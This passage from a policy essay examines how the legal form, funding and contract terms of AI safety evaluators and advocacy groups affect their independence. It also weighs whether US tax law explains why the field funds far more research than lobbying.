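The EU has similar rules for audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, the platform pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also can't have provided other services related to the audit's subject in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to provide any for the next 12.

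These laws don't cover the safety assessments at OpenAI, but they help identify weak points. If Apollo assessed OpenAI's monitoring and then sold OpenAI a monitoring tool, the European rule would treat that as a conflict of interest. Goodfire's position is harder, even apart from Anthropic's stake in it, because it is helping to fix the training it is assessing. It would be judging its own work if it later vouched for the result.

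American AI law sets few rules for these terms. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53, as California passed it in 2025, requires the largest developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", usually meaning a wait before someone can move between an auditor and its client. These rules are contractual, so OpenAI and its assessors can agree to change them.

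### Judging an evaluator from outside

A funder, journalist or legislator can learn a lot by asking an evaluator these questions about its agreement with an AI company.

| Question | Good answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors or a public body, or many clients who each supply a small part of its income | One developer supplies most of its fees, tokens or investment |
| Who approves publication? | The company can remove specific secrets but can't block a conclusion | The company must approve the whole report, or can delay it without a deadline |
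| Who chooses the staff and the questions? | The evaluator, after basic security checks | The company can reject staff without giving reasons and decides what they examine |
| What can staff talk about? | They can speak privately with any employee and describe their working conditions | They can meet only approved employees and can't say what the company refused |
| Who sees the full findings? | A body with power to act on them, such as a regulator or a safety committee | Only the managers whose work the evaluator assessed |
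| What does the evaluator disclose? | The contract's main terms, its funding, its conflicts and any refused requests | That it "worked with" the company |

Evaluators could report their working conditions in a common format. Transluce will describe its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare the terms of an assessment at OpenAI with those of one at Anthropic without piecing them together from announcements and news reports.

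It is especially useful to know which access requests a company refused, because a finding of no problems means much less if the evaluator received only four of the ten things it asked for than if it received all ten. Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

An evaluator's past reports are also good evidence. A report that the host clearly disliked is reassuring if the evaluator kept its access afterward. For example, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October, and OpenAI then agreed to further work. An evaluator with only favorable reports may simply have worked with careful companies, so a reader would need to check its contracts before drawing a conclusion.

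Legal form affects how much an outsider can check about an evaluator's income without the evaluator's help. A charity's annual return shows its total income from fees, so a reader can see whether most of its money comes from clients, but not who those clients are. A public benefit corporation (PBC) doesn't have to publish that total. A funder could require a PBC to publish the total, and the share that comes from its largest AI client, as a condition of a grant.

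## How far legal form explains the field's mix of research and advocacy

Bargaining power seems to matter more than legal form when evaluators negotiate with AI companies. Legal form might matter more for the field as a whole, which employs several policy researchers for every advocate.

### The claim and how to test it

US tax and company law may steer AI safety money away from lobbying and toward publishable research, expert advice and, more recently, products that customers will buy. This could happen through the limit on how much a charity may lobby and through the rules for funders. Donors generally get no deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(4), and private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying.

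If the lobbying ceiling matters, charities should spend close to it and open affiliates when they reach it. If the donor rules matter, advocacy should grow when more money comes from people and companies they don't affect. Groups that change legal form should also change their work, and the mix of research and advocacy should differ between countries with different rules. The claim that legal form explains this mix would be weaker if charities stayed far below their limits, or if the mix changed a lot while the law stayed the same.

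501(c)(4)s lobby more than charities, but people set them up because they already want to lobby, so simply comparing the two can't settle how much legal form explains. Changes within one organization over time are better evidence.

### Counting researchers and advocates

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The 500 worked at 49 organizations, and their number had been growing by about 30% a year.

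No one appears to have counted AI safety organizations by legal form. Counting them would be difficult because many apparent organizations are projects inside a charity. For example, a commenter on Elizabeth's post about fiscal sponsorship pointed out that the research group AI Impacts was legally part of MIRI.

In his 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He used job titles on websites and LinkedIn, and excluded technical safety researchers.

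Green-Lowe also left out his own staff of ten and Epoch AI's 22. Adding only his staff, as advocates, would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1, while adding only Epoch AI's, as researchers, would raise it to 4.0. The job titles create more uncertainty. He counted policy analysts as researchers, but an analyst may spend much of the week briefing officials. Charity law also gives groups a reason to present policy work as research, because a balanced study doesn't count as lobbying.

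The gap in money looks even wider. One of Green-Lowe's former colleagues estimated that about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, went to the kind of direct advocacy that 501(c)(4)s do. This is a rough guess based partly on public grant lists, and the colleague thought the true share could be from 1% to 15%.

The legal limit on lobbying can't easily explain a share that small. Suppose 80 charities spent the whole $800 million, at $10 million each. Under the 501(h) formula, each could spend $650,000 on lobbying, for a total of $52 million. That is more than two and a half times the estimate, even before counting any lobbying by 501(c)(4)s. Real budgets vary, and some of the money goes to universities and companies, but charities as a group seem able to lobby much more without reaching the limit.

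### How much of their allowance charities use

The table applies the formula to four charities' 2024 spending, assuming each had made the 501(h) election. The spending figures come from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* (METR's full name), MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) and Longterm Wiki's *Pauseai Us*.

| Charity | Spending in 2024 | Lobbying allowance | Of which grassroots |
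|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $17.4m | $1m | $250,000 |
| METR | $8.2m | $562,000 | $140,000 |
| MIRI | $6.5m | $475,000 | $119,000 |
| PauseAI US | $249,000 | $50,000 | $12,000 |

These are ceilings, and a charity reports its actual lobbying spending on Schedule C of its tax return. Federal lobbying filings allow a rough check of spending by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and grades companies. According to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, the institute's filings total about $450,000 through March 2026. If it had spent all of that in 2024, it would have used 45% of that year's allowance.

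The filings leave out some activities that tax law counts as lobbying, such as lobbying state legislatures. But the institute's director of policy and director of US policy together received about $406,000 in pay and benefits in 2024. Even if both had done nothing but lobby, adding their pay to the $450,000 would bring the total to about $856,000, still below the limit.

That calculation overstates two costs but omits others, including overhead and additional staff. Some lobbying costs may also appear in an affiliate's accounts. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026) list $1.1 million due from related organizations at the end of 2025.

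MIRI's spending illustrates how much campaigning the ceiling allows. Its outreach program cost at least $1.76 million in 2024, almost four times its total lobbying allowance and about 15 times its grassroots allowance. This can be lawful because explaining the dangers of AI to the public isn't lobbying unless it involves specific legislation.

The Center for AI Policy could lobby without limit, but it reported an amount that a charity could also have spent. Legis1, which compiles lobbying disclosures, lists nine that name Green-Lowe, totaling $483,720. Each normally covers a quarter, so this is about $215,000 a year, or $242,000 if one of the nine was only a registration. A charity with a $2 million budget could spend $250,000 a year on lobbying.

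The center would still have had trouble operating as a charity. It endorsed two candidates for Congress, and its main goal was to pass legislation. Either could have disqualified it from charity status, however little it spent on lobbying.

The Center for AI Safety's affiliate, the Action Fund, is a better example of a group that needed more freedom to lobby. Its spending rose from about $139,000 in 2023 to $2.4 million in 2024, the year of the SB 1047 campaign, according to Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' returns. Not all of this was lobbying, but the formula's $1 million cap on lobbying would have restricted a charity much more.

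### How much the donor rules matter

The rules for donors probably have more effect than the ceiling. Suppose a deduction saves a donor 35 cents per dollar. For $65,000 of their own money, the donor can give $100,000 to a charity or $65,000 to a 501(c)(4). They would prefer the 501(c)(4) only if they thought a dollar of advocacy did at least 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research. That is a significant disadvantage, but a donor who thought advocacy was twice as effective would still choose the 501(c)(4).

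The restrictions on institutions are harder to get around. Green-Lowe's former colleague estimated that about 38% of US giving comes from foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programs, which often can't or won't fund 501(c)(4)s. But the field's largest funder had its own 501(c)(4) that could pay for lobbying, so its preference for research was at least partly a choice.

Advocacy then grew quickly without a change in these rules. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by June 2026, four times the estimate for the whole field's yearly spending on direct advocacy. A quarter of that money came from Anthropic, which isn't subject to the limits on foundations. This is some evidence that the donor rules matter. But Anthropic could have made the same gift years earlier, so the law can't explain the timing. The political fight over AI regulation seems a more likely cause.

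### Green-Lowe's argument that funders neglect advocacy

Green-Lowe thinks the ratio of researchers to advocates is backwards. Research on AI governance reduces risk only if someone persuades officials to act on it, so its value depends on how many advocates are available to use it. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A crew of 1,000 builders can make good use of a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two would do better with another builder.

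He ranks work by how directly it changes AI companies' incentives. Passing a law is the most direct, followed by advocating for it, drafting it, commenting on someone else's proposal and writing general theory. In his view, most governance research falls in the last two groups. He lists 11 policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to politicians. He also says that at least five congressional offices he met in December 2024 were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A short meeting could fix that gap in their knowledge, but new research wouldn't have.

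Green-Lowe mainly blames the funders' backgrounds. He reviewed the careers of grantmaking staff at five major AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts. Only one person clearly qualified as a political expert, and the rest of the five came from counting people's part-time or brief experience. He also criticizes the funders for judging proposals informally, without written scoring criteria.

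Neither cause is a matter of law, even though Green-Lowe ran a 501(c)(4) that couldn't raise enough money and so had every reason to notice if tax law was the main obstacle.

His evidence about the funders is suggestive but can't show what caused what. A field made up mostly of researchers will tend to have grantmakers who used to be researchers, even if their backgrounds don't affect their decisions. He also had to decide how much partial experience should count, and he was criticizing funders who had turned him down.

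### Replies to Green-Lowe

One commenter on the fourth post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, warned that advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue. The commenter argued that advocates had created lasting Republican opposition just by persuading the Biden administration to adopt some of their ideas. Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last and said advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. His answer supports careful advocacy but also implies that advocacy can do harm when done carelessly. A failed research paper mostly wastes money, so a cautious funder has a reason to prefer research.

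Another commenter said that many people see technical research as more promising than lobbying against a rich industry, because AI companies would adopt a good safety technique if it was cheap enough. The commenter didn't find this argument conclusive and wanted the field to fund both, partly because few people have the skills for both. Green-Lowe replied that he was comparing advocacy with governance research, not technical research, and the commenter then agreed with him.

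Other readers suspected that funders had private reasons for rejecting his group. Its co-founder had left within a year, and the former colleague who made the funding estimate later said it had hired too quickly. These problems may explain why his group closed, but not the ratio across the field.

The strongest defense of the funders may be that they didn't know what to advocate. Green-Lowe quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to AI, or even on whether speeding up its development was good or bad. By 2023 Muehlhauser tentatively supported some policies. A funder that doesn't know which law it wants should pay for research first, then put more money into advocacy as it becomes more confident. Green-Lowe's complaint was therefore more convincing in 2025 than it would have been in 2021.

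### Caution about naming the risks

The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, made a similar argument in July 2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The post repeats the ratio of 3.6 and proposes at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. CeSIA does this kind of work, so its head has an interest in the conclusion, as the post acknowledges.

The post describes a similar shortage outside the United States and estimates that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. The American lobbying formula doesn't apply to French groups, so it can't directly explain the shortage there. American foundations' rules can still affect groups abroad that depend on their grants.

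The author's main explanation is culture. Research brings status, while persuading officials is mostly invisible. Funders also consider a second group with the same message redundant. Talent programs train researchers, but there is no similar route into lobbying.

Many groups also avoid naming the risks that worry them most. About ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risks, not even cyberattacks, because the groups feared that officials who disagreed would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign, but it had earlier removed a page about risks from its website to look more institutional. The author now considers that removal a mistake.

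Tax law can't explain this caution, because even an American charity can describe a danger without using any of its lobbying allowance. The groups worried about losing credibility and invitations to meetings. The author accepts that this worry is reasonable and says international institutions rarely give much of a role to organizations that only do advocacy.

Fear of losing access to AI companies is a narrower explanation. It may well affect evaluators like METR, whose confidentiality rules limit what staff can say, but most think tanks don't have such access. A reputation for neutrality probably matters to more groups, including Epoch AI.

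### Investors and the growth of safety products

Company law has a clearer effect on safety products. Goodfire had raised at least $200 million by February 2026, which no charity could have done by selling shares. That is about six times what the Future of Life Institute, METR and MIRI together spent in 2024, though the comparison isn't exact because Goodfire's investors were paying for several years of growth.

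A group's legal form determines whether it can take investment, but investors choose which groups to fund largely on the basis of customer demand. They will pay for a tool that finds faults in AI models because companies may buy it. They have much less reason to fund a study of international treaties, whatever the legal form of the group producing it.

Startups and advocacy groups compete mainly for people, since a researcher who joins a startup can't also work at a think tank. Venture money doesn't necessarily reduce funding for advocacy, because most venture funds would never have given it to a lobbying group.

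### Cases that test the claim

These cases compare groups before and after a change, or groups whose form or work differs.

| Case | Legal form | Work | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Stayed a charity | Moved from mostly secret technical research to policy and public communication | No |
| Center for AI Safety | Added a 501(c)(4) | The affiliate spent heavily in the year it promoted a state bill | Yes, though the wish to lobby may have come first |
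| Apollo Research | Changed from a sponsored project to a PBC | Added a product and kept its evaluations and policy work | Partly |
| METR and Apollo Research | Charity and PBC | Both evaluate advanced models | No |
| Epoch AI and PauseAI US | Both charities | One avoids policy recommendations; the other campaigns for a pause in AI development | No |

MIRI is the strongest evidence against the claim, because its work changed so much while its legal form stayed the same. Its finances also fit Green-Lowe's explanation. In 2024, MIRI took in $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million, covering the difference from its reserves. It could therefore put money into outreach without persuading funders that outreach was worthwhile. A group that needed a new grant every year would have found this much harder.

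PauseAI US shows how a small charity can campaign within tight limits. Its lobbying allowance of about $50,000 would barely pay for one employee. But it relies partly on local volunteers, whose unpaid time doesn't count toward the allowance. It also calls for an international treaty, and such calls generally don't count as lobbying until negotiations begin.

### Limits that groups set for themselves

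One way to tell a legal limit from a voluntary one is to ask whether the group's board could drop it. A charity's board can't endorse a candidate and keep the charity's tax exemption, but Epoch AI's board could allow policy recommendations, and METR's could accept fees from AI companies.

Some limits fall between legal requirements and an organization's own choices. METR can't publish secrets it has agreed to protect, but it chose to sign those agreements. A sponsored project may have to follow rules set by its sponsor's board. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures stopped one of its projects, Giving What We Can, from running its yearly drive for donation pledges, although no law required it to. The project's director said that the board had made a cautious rule and didn't have time to consider exceptions.

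A group can also limit itself because it misunderstands the law, and the researchers in The Conversation suspect many charities do. If the researchers are right, the law reduces lobbying by more than its limits require, and better legal advice would change some groups' behavior even if the law stayed the same.

A donor can ask a charity why it doesn't lobby. A charity that can state its lobbying allowance in dollars has probably made a deliberate choice, while one that says charities aren't allowed to lobby has misunderstood the rules.
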